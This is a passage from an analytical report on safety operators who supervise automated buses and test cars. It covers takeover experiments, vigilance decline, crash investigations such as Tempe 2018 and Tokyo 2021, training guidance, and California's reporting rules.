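|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 23.7 (2.7) | 21.0 (3.4) |
| Fluctuation in speed (m/s) | 1.0 (1.0) | 2.6 (1.5) |
| Fluctuation in jerk (m/s³) | 4.4 (2.4) | 5.5 (1.7) |
| Sideways instability (index) | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.08) |

Voluntary takeovers were smoother on average. However, drivers in mandatory takeovers often had to swerve around an obstacle, while drivers in voluntary takeovers did not, so the difference does not show that choosing when to take over makes people drive better.

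Ansar and Farooq conclude that voluntary takeovers varied more than mandatory ones, but their results are mixed. Speed and stability varied more among mandatory takeovers, while jerk and drivers' ratings of how demanding the takeover was varied more among voluntary ones.

They did not test why. One likely reason is that an alert puts all drivers in much the same situation, whereas drivers who choose for themselves take over at different moments and for different reasons. A driver who takes over on an empty road out of boredom will find it easy, but one who does so in heavy traffic at night because the car makes them nervous may not. If so, the variation comes from the circumstances as much as from the drivers. The same would then apply to operators, who take over early for reasons ranging from running behind schedule to fearing a collision.

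In a pre-emptive takeover, the operator chooses when to act, as in a voluntary takeover, but may be responding to a real obstacle, as in a mandatory one. *The Effect of Varying Levels of Vehicle Automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018) used a task that combines these features better. Drivers had to take back control from a partly automated car to overtake, so the researchers could compare the manoeuvre with the same one in ordinary driving. An experiment on operators could use a similar task, in which they take over to pass a van that the bus is known to stop behind.

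Ansar and Farooq also found that drivers rated each further voluntary takeover in a scenario as slightly more demanding. This is weak evidence that frequent intervention tires operators, because only 14 of the takeovers were a driver's third or later, and people who keep taking control may be those who found the drive stressful to begin with.

### The vigilance decrement

The experiments so far test whether people can respond to an error, but most give them little time to get bored. A safety operator may have watched the bus drive properly for an hour before it makes a mistake. People get worse at detecting rare events as a monitoring task goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Psychologists began to study it during the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched the screen.

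A decline in detection can have two causes, which signal detection theory can distinguish. The operator in the earlier example catches 90% of the bus's errors and takes over needlessly on 10% of clean passes. Suppose that after an hour, the same operator catches only 70% of errors. If needless takeovers have also dropped, to about 2%, the operator can still tell good driving from bad as well as before but now wants more evidence before acting, assuming the evidence follows the usual bell-shaped curves. If needless takeovers are still at 10%, the operator has become worse at telling good driving from bad.

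The first change can be a sensible response to an hour without errors, since the operator now has reason to think the bus is more reliable. Reminding the operator how serious a missed error would be might reverse it. The second change is more likely to require a rest. Trial managers cannot tell the two changes apart by counting only missed errors. They also need to know how many takeovers were needless, which they seldom know on a real road.

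One main explanation for why monitoring wears people down is that the task is too dull, so they become less alert and their minds wander. The other is that it is too demanding, because constant attention uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers. Some extra activity on a quiet stretch of road should help operators if the problem is dullness, but make matters worse if it is overload.

Some evidence suggests that drivers take over best after a moderate workload. In a 2020 experiment cited by Ansar and Farooq, people played Tetris at different levels of difficulty while the car drove, and they took over worse after a very low or very high workload. The car would alert these drivers, so the finding does not justify giving safety operators a game to play. A task that keeps the operator's eyes on the road, such as naming hazards aloud to a colleague, would be a safer way to add some workload.

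### Why watching is work

An automated bus may rarely make errors but still pass many places where one could occur. Supervising it can therefore be less restful than it looks to passengers, who see the operator sitting with their hands in their lap.

Suppose a 12-minute circuit has 30 such places, including junctions, crossings and parked vans. In an hour the operator passes 150 of them. At each one, they have to predict what the bus should do, compare this with what it is doing, and be ready to intervene. If the bus errs twice in the hour, 148 of these checks find no error. The operator still has to make them all, because the two places where the bus errs look the same as the others until it is nearly too late to intervene. A driver makes similar checks, but acts on them by steering and braking, which also give constant feedback.

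An operator can therefore be tired without being sleepy. Liang and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 review, defining fatigue as exhaustion from either a high mental workload or long passive monitoring, and drowsiness as a strong inclination to sleep. Either can slow a takeover. The distinction helps explain how the Linköping shuttle operators could stay wide awake and still fail to look behind them.

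The Linköping results, published in 2025, also suggest that vigilance may not decline steadily, since the operators' scanning was no worse late in the shift. But the operators had breaks between measurements. Vigilance could decline during a single long turn in the seat and recover after a short rest, in which case the length of each turn would matter more than the length of the shift.

### How far the results apply to working operators

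We would expect working operators to do better than the average person in a simulator. They are trained, they know that the vehicle makes mistakes, and watching it is their job. Among Ansar and Farooq's participants, those who had been through a takeover before tended to respond faster to an alert. Operators also have fewer distractions. A study for DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance association, found that other tasks do the most harm when drivers have to recognise the need for a takeover without an alert.

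Participants also have an advantage, because they encounter far more failures than safety operators do. In Mole and colleagues' study, participants encountered one every 15 seconds. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated drive included a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that participants could not learn where to look, but anyone who had completed one drive could guess that the next would also include a failure.

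The time between takeovers varies widely among operators. By their own estimates, three of the Milton Park bus operators took over every three to six minutes on the first route. Waymo's cars around Phoenix in 2019 disengaged at least once every 226 miles, which at an average of 20 mph could mean 11 hours between disengagements. Results from people who expect a failure at any moment may apply reasonably well to the bus operators but are probably far too optimistic for the robotaxi operators.

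Frequent errors seem to keep people watching. DEKRA reported in 2024 that its test subjects' monitoring of the driving task rose to 54% after they experienced a silent error. This supports the suggestion that the Milton Park bus's imperfections kept its operators alert.

Frequent takeovers are less reassuring if most of them are pre-emptive. An operator who takes the wheel at the same three places on every lap practises switching from watching to driving, but does not practise noticing unexpected errors. The number of interventions per trip is therefore a poor guide to how well an operator would deal with a silent failure. The number of unexpected errors the operator has caught is a better one.

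The time before a vehicle leaves its lane also depends on its width. Mole and colleagues treated the car as a point in the middle of a lane 3 metres wide, so it had to drift 1.5 metres to leave the road. A bus 2.5 metres wide has 0.25 metres to spare on each side. If a vehicle travelling at speed *v* stops turning on a bend of radius *r*, it drifts sideways by about *v*²*t*² ÷ 2*r* in *t* seconds. At 8 metres per second on their bend of radius 80 metres, the drift is about 0.4 × *t*² metres. The point takes 1.9 seconds to drift 1.5 metres (slightly less than in the experiment, where the failure came on gradually). The side of the bus crosses the edge of the lane after 0.8 seconds.

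No participant in the experiment could reliably respond that quickly. On such a bend, even an alert operator who waits for the bus to make a steering error will be too late. The operator would have to be holding the wheel already or have taken over before the bend. The bus might cross the line by only a few centimetres, which is harmless if the road beside it is empty. If a lorry is coming the other way, an early takeover may be the only way to avoid a collision.

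## Crash investigations of missing, late and harmful interventions

Researchers running an experiment decide how long a driver has to respond to a failure, but crash investigators have to work it out afterwards from video, vehicle data and interviews. Their reports describe operators who looked away, and others who were watching but could not help or made things worse.

### An unwatched road in Tempe

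On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator on board, and was travelling at about 45 mph.

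| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
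| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The system discarded its record of the woman's movements each time it reclassified her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It had been failing for more than four seconds without alerting the operator before it detected an emergency. The operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so even an attentive operator could not have known about the misclassification and would have had to notice that the car was not slowing for someone in the road.

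An attentive operator would probably have had time to do that. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact, and street lights lit the woman's path. The car had first detected her earlier, while coming out of a bend, but the NTSB did not assume that anyone would have seen her then, because drivers on a bend mostly watch their own lane. The road looks much darker in the car's video than it did to investigators who visited at the same time of night.

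The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and respond. The lower figure may be slightly cautious. With the hardest braking possible at the site, about 9 metres per second squared, the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph. It could have travelled along the straight for another 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds, before braking had to begin. When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the woman and could not have stopped before reaching her, even with instant braking.

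The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data show that she had not touched it.

Earlier in the same trip, she had responded well when the system warned her that it was about to disengage, taking manual control three seconds later. This illustrates why requested takeovers are a poor guide to how people handle silent failures.

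She also knew the road, having supervised the car on this route 73 times. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch where the crash later happened. That fits the experiments in which people paid less attention on familiar roads, although one operator with a phone is weak evidence of a general effect. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered it, but knowing about the hazard could not help an operator who wasn't looking at the road.

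### Disabled brakes and unwatched videos

Uber designed its system to depend on the operator in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system held back the brakes for one second, without an alert, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If it still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

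Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since sudden braking had injured test drivers. But Uber had passed the risk of a missed hazard on to the operator without alerting her when the system was waiting for her to act. According to the NTSB, Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and not because of a system error or misclassification. This left less room for early takeovers than at Milton Park, where the trainer told operators to take control if in doubt.

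The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy and also found that the car stopped in time or slowed considerably.

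In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the same calculation as before, the operator would have had about 1.3 seconds to start braking in time to stop. A quick test driver could have reacted in that time, but many of the distracted participants in simulator experiments would have been too slow.

Uber could have discovered the operator's phone use before the crash. It banned phone use and had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the operator's recordings, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. The true number could have been much higher, because supervisors usually checked the video only after someone had reported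 a possible violation.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator had recorded events on a laptop, and Uber considered the role unnecessary once a tablet had made the task simpler. The change allowed Uber to run more cars, but it also removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the other operator watching a television show.

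The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber said it regretted the crash and was committed to improving safety, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

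The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it rarely fails. That is plausible, but the case is weak evidence of a vigilance decrement because she chose to look away. She had been on duty for about 45 minutes, investigators ruled out fatigue, and she had put the phone in place before leaving the garage. More frequent breaks would probably not have prevented this crash, but checking the videos might have.

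### A controller out of reach in Las Vegas

On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle in Las Vegas was carrying members of the public for the first time when a lorry reversed into it at low speed. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the attendant saw the lorry in good time but had no practical way to move the shuttle out of the way.

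The shuttle, made by the French company Navya, had no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant needed a hand-held controller to drive it or sound its horn, and the controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The only movement controls within easy reach were emergency stop buttons on the wall.

The shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres and began to slow at 30 metres. Its software was set to stop it 3 metres from any obstacle. Just before the shuttle stopped, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. This was an early intervention in a sense, but the shuttle was already moving at less than 1 mph and would have stopped anyway. The lorry kept moving towards the shuttle. For 11 seconds, the attendant and his passengers waved at the lorry's driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm, until the lorry's front tyre hit the shuttle.

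Eleven seconds is long compared with the response times measured in takeover experiments. If the attendant had been holding the controller, he could almost certainly have sounded the horn. It is less clear that he could also have reversed, because he had just shut off the motor and would have had to switch to manual control and check that the road behind was empty. He told investigators that he had considered reversing but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not intended for emergencies, which was the policy of Keolis, the company operating the shuttle. Moving the controller would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

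The lorry driver had noticed the shuttle, assumed that it would stop a reasonable distance away, and looked the other way to wait for a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed the collision to his reversing and to his assumption that the shuttle would stop, and named the attendant's inability to take manual control in an emergency as a contributing factor. Keolis had told federal regulators when it applied to import the shuttle that its attendants would be positioned where they could take control if needed.

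Stopping sooner would have been a more useful early intervention. An attendant who knew that the shuttle always pulled up 3 metres from an obstacle could have pressed the button while it was still 20 metres from the lorry, which might have given the driver enough room to finish his manoeuvre. But on the first day of service, the attendant had little reason to expect trouble from the shuttle's usual stopping distance.

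### A restarted bus in Tokyo

The operator of a Toyota e-Palette bus had more control over it than the attendant in Las Vegas had over the vehicle there, but he could not steer it in normal mode. On 26 August 2021, the bus injured Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, on a crossing in the Paralympic athletes' village in Tokyo. His cuts and bruises kept him out of his event, according to the BBC's *Tokyo 2020*.

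*自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), by Japan's committee for investigating automated vehicle accidents (自動運転車事故調査委員会), describes the bus operator's controls. A touchscreen had a "GO" button, which restarted the bus after it had braked for somebody at a crossing, and a "SLOW DOWN" button. Emergency stops had a separate physical button. The operator had to watch the surroundings at all times, as in any Level 2 vehicle.

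The bus was turning right at a T-junction without traffic lights when it detected a person and braked. In a statement four days after the crash, Toyota (2021) said the bus had stopped and the operator had restarted it after confirming that conditions were safe. The committee found he had restarted it just before it stopped completely. The bus then accelerated automatically towards its preset speed.

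Kitazono was walking along the pavement and turned towards the crossing about four seconds before the bus stopped. The operator pressed "SLOW DOWN" just before Kitazono stepped into the road. According to Toyota, the bus's sensors then triggered its brakes and the operator also applied the emergency brakes, but Kitazono walked into the side of the bus before it stopped.

Pressing "GO" had also changed what the bus would brake for. Before the restart, it braked for anyone on the crossing in its lane or on the pavement nearby. After the restart, it still checked the crossing but ignored the pavement, so the operator had to anticipate that somebody there was about to cross.

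The operator cancelled the bus's stop, allowed it to accelerate and slowed it too late, so this was not a case of an operator taking over from a bus that was driving safely and then causing a crash. The case shows the risk of overriding a vehicle's cautious behaviour to keep traffic moving, which operators at Milton Park and in Germany also did. It is not evidence against taking over early to slow down, since pressing "SLOW DOWN" a second or two earlier might have prevented the injury.

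The operator had some reason to think the way was clear. A guide at the junction was holding pedestrians back, as his security company had taught him, although pedestrians had priority and he should have been stopping the bus. Toyota had asked for traffic lights there, but the organisers chose to use guides instead. The committee attributed the crash to the operator's late prediction and judgement, the behaviour of the guide and the pedestrian, and poor coordination between the organisations involved.

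In January 2022, police referred the 39-year-old operator to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving and found no fault with the bus, according to Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022). This is compatible with the committee's conclusion because the committee was trying to prevent similar accidents, while the police had to decide whether an individual had broken the law.

Lack of training is not an obvious explanation. Toyota's operators had about 33 hours of practical training at its own site, including four in a driving simulator, plus 98 hours of online classes and practice in the village. Milton Park's operators had less than two days of training.

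Each emergency stop disrupted the whole service. It cut all power to the bus, which a specialist then had to come and recover, and the control room told every other bus in operation, up to 10 more, to pull in at a nearby stop. Under the decision rule for early takeovers, this disruption should make operators wait for stronger evidence before pressing the emergency stop button. They still pressed it 42 times during the Olympic period and three times during the Paralympics, including in this crash.

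In this case, pressing the button also destroyed evidence, because the power cut erased the detailed sensor data before the computer could save them. The records of speed, braking and button presses survived. After an override, investigators normally cannot tell what the vehicle would have done next, but here they also lost some of the data on what it had detected before the override.

### A prompt takeover in Mountain View

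On 19 October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of a road in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to enter its lane to pass a lorry. Waymo wrote in its *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with the state, that the test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began to move into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The Waymo car's right rear corner hit the motorcycle, and the rider went to hospital.

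The test driver did not see the motorcyclist, according to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a statement by the company's chief executive. The driver was watching the car on his left and reacted quickly to what he thought would be a collision. The motorcycle had been behind him until moments earlier. If he had glanced at the right-hand lane before the motorcycle moved into it, he would have seen an empty space, so he would have needed to check again just before steering to see the motorcycle.

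This was a pre-emptive takeover only if the driver expected the Waymo car to fail to respond to the other vehicle. He may instead have reacted to that vehicle as he would have done in his own car, without predicting an error. Neither of Waymo's accounts attributes a mistake to the automation.

Waymo said its system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle and, according to a simulation, would have avoided the collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane. This is credible because the manoeuvre would have kept the Waymo car out of the motorcyclist's lane. But Waymo ran the simulation itself and did not publish the details needed to check it, and the result depends on how the other driver would have responded. Waymo also had an interest in the result, and used the crash as an example of what self-driving cars could prevent.

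Even if the simulation is right, the driver was not necessarily wrong to take over. He could have taken control and slowed down in his lane, much as the car would have done. The injury resulted from his choice of manoeuvre, which was a separate decision from taking over. A driver who changes lanes needs to know what is in the other lane, and the operators in Linköping often failed to look to the side or behind even when nothing urgent was happening.

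In a similar case from Uber's records, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane, and the operator took control to avoid it, steered away and hit a parked car. That may still have been better than a head-on collision, so a crash after a takeover is not necessarily worse than what would have happened otherwise.

### A sudden swerve in Hachioji

An error can also develop so quickly that an operator has hardly any chance to correct it. On 29 August 2025, an automated bus carrying a driver and 12 passengers at about 20 km/h in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, suddenly turned left and hit a tree. Three people had minor injuries. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) attributes the crash to a design flaw that made the control software steer sharply towards an old target position. The system's collision avoidance did not activate.

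The bus hit the tree at about 10 km/h. If it slowed steadily and the tree was 8 metres away when the swerve began (a distance assumed for illustration), the driver had just under two seconds to notice the error, decide what to do and stop the bus. Because a bus takes several metres to stop, the driver would have had even less time before needing to brake. The drop in speed does not show who or what was braking.

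It is also hard to see how the driver could have anticipated the swerve. The flaw dated from the bus's development, and the model had already received approval for Level 4 operation elsewhere. This bus may have shown no earlier problems, unlike one that brakes for the same roadworks sign every day. In December, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's planned safety measures included training for such "fail-safe drivers", but it also called for limits on sudden steering and an independent collision avoidance system. The technical changes are probably more important, because even a well-trained driver needs time to act.

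### Comparing the points of failure

The crashes have different main points of failure, so different measures might have prevented them.

| Crash | Time available to the operator | Main point of failure | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | 2 to 4 seconds | No attention | Checks on phone use, a second operator, working emergency brakes |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | 11 seconds after stopping | No usable control | A controller in the attendant's hand and permission to use it |
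| Tokyo, 2021 | Less than 4 seconds after the pedestrian turned | Wrong expectation | Waiting before the restart, or slowing sooner |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Not published | Wrong manoeuvre after takeover | Slowing down without changing lanes |
| Hachioji, 2025 | Probably less than 2 seconds | Too little time | Limits on steering, independent emergency brakes |

The classification of the Tokyo crash is partly an inference. The committee found that the operator predicted the pedestrian's movement too late, which suggests that he expected the pedestrian to wait. The Milton Park operator who let his bus mount the kerb had a wrong expectation about the vehicle rather than about another person. A camera that checks whether operators are looking at the road would not have detected either mistake.

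These categories can overlap. The Tempe operator may have looked away because she wrongly expected the car to cope. *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a casebook by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), adds a type of error that combines inattention and wrong expectations. In some trials, drivers damaged property after a mistake in switching between automated and manual driving. The ministry attributes one example to looking away and another to trusting the system too much. An operator who is wrong about whether the system is driving may not realise that a takeover is needed.

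### Why crash files cannot give a success rate

Crash files leave out nearly all successful early takeovers because there is no crash to investigate. Suppose one company's operators take over early 10,000 times and crash in 10 of those cases, while another's take over early 100 times and also crash in 10. The first company's early takeovers end without a crash 99.9% of the time and the second's 90% of the time, but each company's files contain 10 crashes.

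Uber's crash records can't show how often takeovers end in a collision, because they omit takeovers that prevented one. Apart from the Tempe crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. Uber's vehicle struck something in the other two, and in one of those the operator had taken over and hit a parked car. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and any operator who braked early for a person crossing there would not appear among the 37.

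The crashes that investigators examine are also not a random sample. The NTSB investigated a minor collision in Las Vegas that injured nobody but happened during the first American trial to carry the public on an automated shuttle in live traffic. Japanese authorities selected the e-Palette crash partly because of its publicity. The transport ministry's casebook lists one incident related to automated driving in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024, but it covers only cases known to the authorities, and the ministry attributes the increase to the growing number of trials.

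Crash statistics can also omit harmful takeovers. Waymo ticked "conventional mode" on the form for the Mountain View crash because the test driver was in control at impact, so a count of only autonomous-mode crashes would exclude it.

Calculating a success rate for early takeovers would require a record of all of them, including the uneventful ones, and an estimate of what would have happened without each. Waymo's replays of its 2019 driving around Phoenix came closer to this than any crash investigation, because they covered every disengagement. But they did not distinguish operators who had expected an error from those reacting to one.

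## Training, takeover rules, reporting and the move to remote supervision

Uber banned its operators from using phones, but the operator in the Tempe crash streamed a television show anyway. A written rule is evidence of what an organisation expects of its operators, but finding out whether they follow it requires checks on the road or in the recordings.

### Four sets of guidance

Trials in Britain need no permit. The law requires insurance, a roadworthy vehicle and a driver or operator who can resume control. The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) adds recommendations, and ignoring them is not an offence in itself but may affect who is liable after a crash. On 24 June 2026 the government revised the code, partly to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The details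 below are from the 2023 version, so some may have changed.

PAS 1884, from the British standards body BSI, is a free guide for organisations that run trials. Its American counterparts are SAE International's J3018 and a best-practice document from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019). SAE International rewrote J3018 in 2020 to incorporate the consortium's guidance, so their agreement is not independent support for either document.

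The consortium suggests selecting safety operators with at least three years of driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019). The UK government strongly recommends several years of experience with the relevant type of vehicle. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of its 2026 rules, requires test drivers to have three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. These criteria exclude bad drivers, but a clean record is weak evidence that someone will notice an automated vehicle's mistakes.

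The four documents also emphasise different things in training. The consortium's training starts with basic driving, then covers the automated system and then public roads, with periodic re-evaluation. According to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, SAE International recommends classroom teaching and practice in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads, plus evasive driving for people who supervise early prototypes. Evasive driving is relevant because an operator can take over promptly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre, as happened in Mountain View.

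BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide* covers the training topics most relevant to early takeovers, including the trial route, the points where control changes hands, and both expected and unexpected vehicle behaviour. Training in unexpected behaviour could help prevent mismatches between what operators expect the vehicle to do and what it does.

California requires companies to match training to the driver's experience and the maturity of the technology. That makes sense for a rough prototype, which needs an experienced driver. But a company might take the rule as a reason to train people less for a mature system. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems might need the most training.

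### How much authority operators have to act early

British guidance allows early takeovers. The UK government asks operators to anticipate when they will have to intervene and expects them to watch both the road and the vehicle's systems, so that they can resume control even without a prompt from the system. The guidance also recommends an audible warning for malfunctions, but this cannot help if a failure does not trigger the warning.

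California's test drivers must know the technology's limitations and be able to take physical control at any time. In its reasons for the 2026 rules, the California DMV explains that drivers have to monitor the vehicle's surroundings, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system reacts to those surroundings. An operator who did all this would have a good chance of anticipating an error.

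Neither government specifies how likely an error must be before an operator should act. A general rule probably can't, since the threshold depends on whether the error would cause a jolt or a death. Under the British code, one company could train operators to take over whenever they are in doubt, while another could train them to let the bus correct itself unless someone is in danger. A trial's own instructions are therefore better evidence than the national code of how early its operators are supposed to act.

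### Crew size, breaks and fatigue

According to Gardner Business Media, SAE International recommends two people in each test vehicle so that one can enter data while the other watches the road, and they can keep each other attentive. The UK government asks organisations only to consider a second operator.

SAE International's standard also has guidelines on how long a driver should work between breaks. The British code recommends procedures against fatigue, which could include limits on daily hours and on each spell of supervision, but the organisation sets the numbers. Milton Park's operators tried both one-hour and two-hour turns in the driving seat, and the code would have allowed either. In California, test drivers of heavy-duty vehicles must follow the hours-of-service rules for commercial drivers.

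Limits on hours can reduce sleepiness, but operators at a company that follows them all could still often fail to look behind them, like those in Linköping. The UK government also recommends monitoring operators' situational awareness and recording distraction, which is a more direct check on attention. It does not say how to do this, and a camera that only checks whether the eyes are open would not detect that an operator never looks to the rear.

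In *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022) cite research that casts further doubt on keeping operators busy as a remedy. People reacted more slowly the longer they had been away from driving, whether or not they had something else to think about. If this applies to operators, conversation with a colleague would not fully replace Bainbridge's short spells of manual driving. Martelaro and colleagues call for government research into the new tasks and stresses of supervision, and want transit agencies to include operators and their unions when they analyse hazards. This would help here, because operators may know of errors that the engineers have not yet seen.

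### What an audit can establish

In 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the procedures of Argo AI, a developer of automated vehicles, for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers, according to the AVSC. An outside audit is better evidence than a company's own description because an auditor can ask for training records and check whether supervisors watch the recordings.

An audit of procedures does not show whether drivers who follow them catch more errors. To test this, a company could stage the same unexpected errors on a test track for operators with different amounts of training and compare how much time each had left when they took over. The UK government recommends that organisations consider how to measure operators' performance, and BSI's guide covers skills tests and refresher training. A skills test could include staged errors, though operators would expect them.

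### Route familiarisation in Singapore

In April 2026, ComfortDelGro described its "familiarisation" runs in Singapore. Engineers use them to adapt a driving system designed for other countries to local junctions and driving habits, and operators use them to learn how the system behaves there.

The company looks for people who are good at anticipating hazards, following procedures and documenting what they see. Recruits learn about the technology and practise on the road with a qualified supervisor on board. They get a briefing every day before driving and review route conditions before each run. Instructors later give refresher training, and the company reviews video from inside the cabin.

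The daily briefing could be particularly useful for addressing early takeovers. If engineers adjust the software overnight because the vehicle has been hesitating at a junction, the whole team can learn at the briefing that they should let it try the junction again, with a foot over the brake. They can also learn that the change may have made the vehicle not cautious enough elsewhere.

ComfortDelGro does not report how many hours the training takes, how often operators take over, or whether they take over earlier or less often as they learn the route. Its account shows that a company can build route knowledge into operators' daily work, but not how well this prepares them. The video reviews could help answer this if reviewers recorded where operators looked before a takeover, as well as whether they had broken a rule.

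### California stops counting disengagements

California put its new testing rules out for comment on 25 April 2025, revised them in December and January, and adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In a background paper, the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the new rules the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in April 2018.

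The first draft still included disengagement reports, but after companies objected, the California DMV replaced them with other reports, most of which will contain little trace of an early takeover:

| Report | What companies must include | Would an early takeover appear? |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, with a test driver | Takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably | Seldom |
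| Hard braking | Loss of at least 3 m/s in autonomous mode, with braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | No, and it may prevent a reportable event |
| Immobilisations, without a driver | Stops in a travel lane that end only when somebody retrieves or drives the vehicle | No |
| Collisions | Crashes in California that federal rules require companies to report | Only if such a crash follows |
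| Distance | Miles in autonomous mode | No |

The failure reports are monthly and begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if the period began on the day of adoption. Each entry gives the date, time, cause and coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres of latitude, so the reports can show that a system keeps failing at the same junction. The California DMV also requires companies to report a failure whatever a simulation predicts about the outcome, even if a counterfactual replay ends without a crash.

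Takeovers prompted by a failure will sometimes be hard to distinguish from precautionary ones. If a sensor stops working and the driver takes over, the company clearly has to report it. If the software is working as designed but tends to brake late for parked vans, a company might argue that nothing has malfunctioned. Two companies with identical vehicles and equally careful drivers could then report different numbers of takeovers.

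The hard-braking reports cover one of the errors that operators often try to prevent, but only on faster roads. A bus that brakes at 4 metres per second squared in a 20 mph zone can throw a standing passenger to the floor, but the reports would not include it. There is also nothing to report when an operator takes over before the vehicle brakes hard. A low count could therefore mean that the software rarely brakes hard or that operators take over where they expect it to.

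### How a count can discourage early action

The DMV objected that the count was uninformative. A count can also change what operators do, as the earlier decision rule shows, but this is an argument about incentives, not a finding about how test drivers behaved.

In the earlier example, a takeover causes a loss of 1 and acting early reduces the harm from an error by 5, so the operator should take over when the chance of an error is above 20%. If managers hold each takeover against the operator, and the operator feels this as an additional loss of 1, the operator's threshold doubles to 40%. At a roadworks sign where the bus brakes harshly on one pass in three, the operator then no longer takes over. The avoidable harm averages 1.7 per pass, compared with a loss of 1 from a takeover.

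The effect can be worse when an error would injure somebody. If the harm difference is 500, the operator should take over whenever the chance of an error is above 0.2%. An operator who fears losing a bonus, and treats each counted takeover as an additional harm of 10, has a threshold of 11 ÷ 500, or 2.2%. That operator would let the vehicle continue at a place where it makes a dangerous error on 1% of passes.

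A developer may pressure its operators without meaning to. If investors or journalists compare companies by miles per disengagement, managers may praise a shift with few takeovers, and operators will notice. California's new reports do not entirely remove the incentive to discourage takeovers. Before testing without a driver, companies must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver (10,000 for low-speed vehicles) and submit data from that testing, including system failures. They benefit if fewer takeovers count as responses to failures, but they can now reduce that number by classifying takeovers as precautions instead of discouraging them.

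If managers punish operators only for missed errors, operators can protect themselves by taking over everywhere. An operator's record is easier to judge if it includes what the operator expected and why.

### A proposed takeover log

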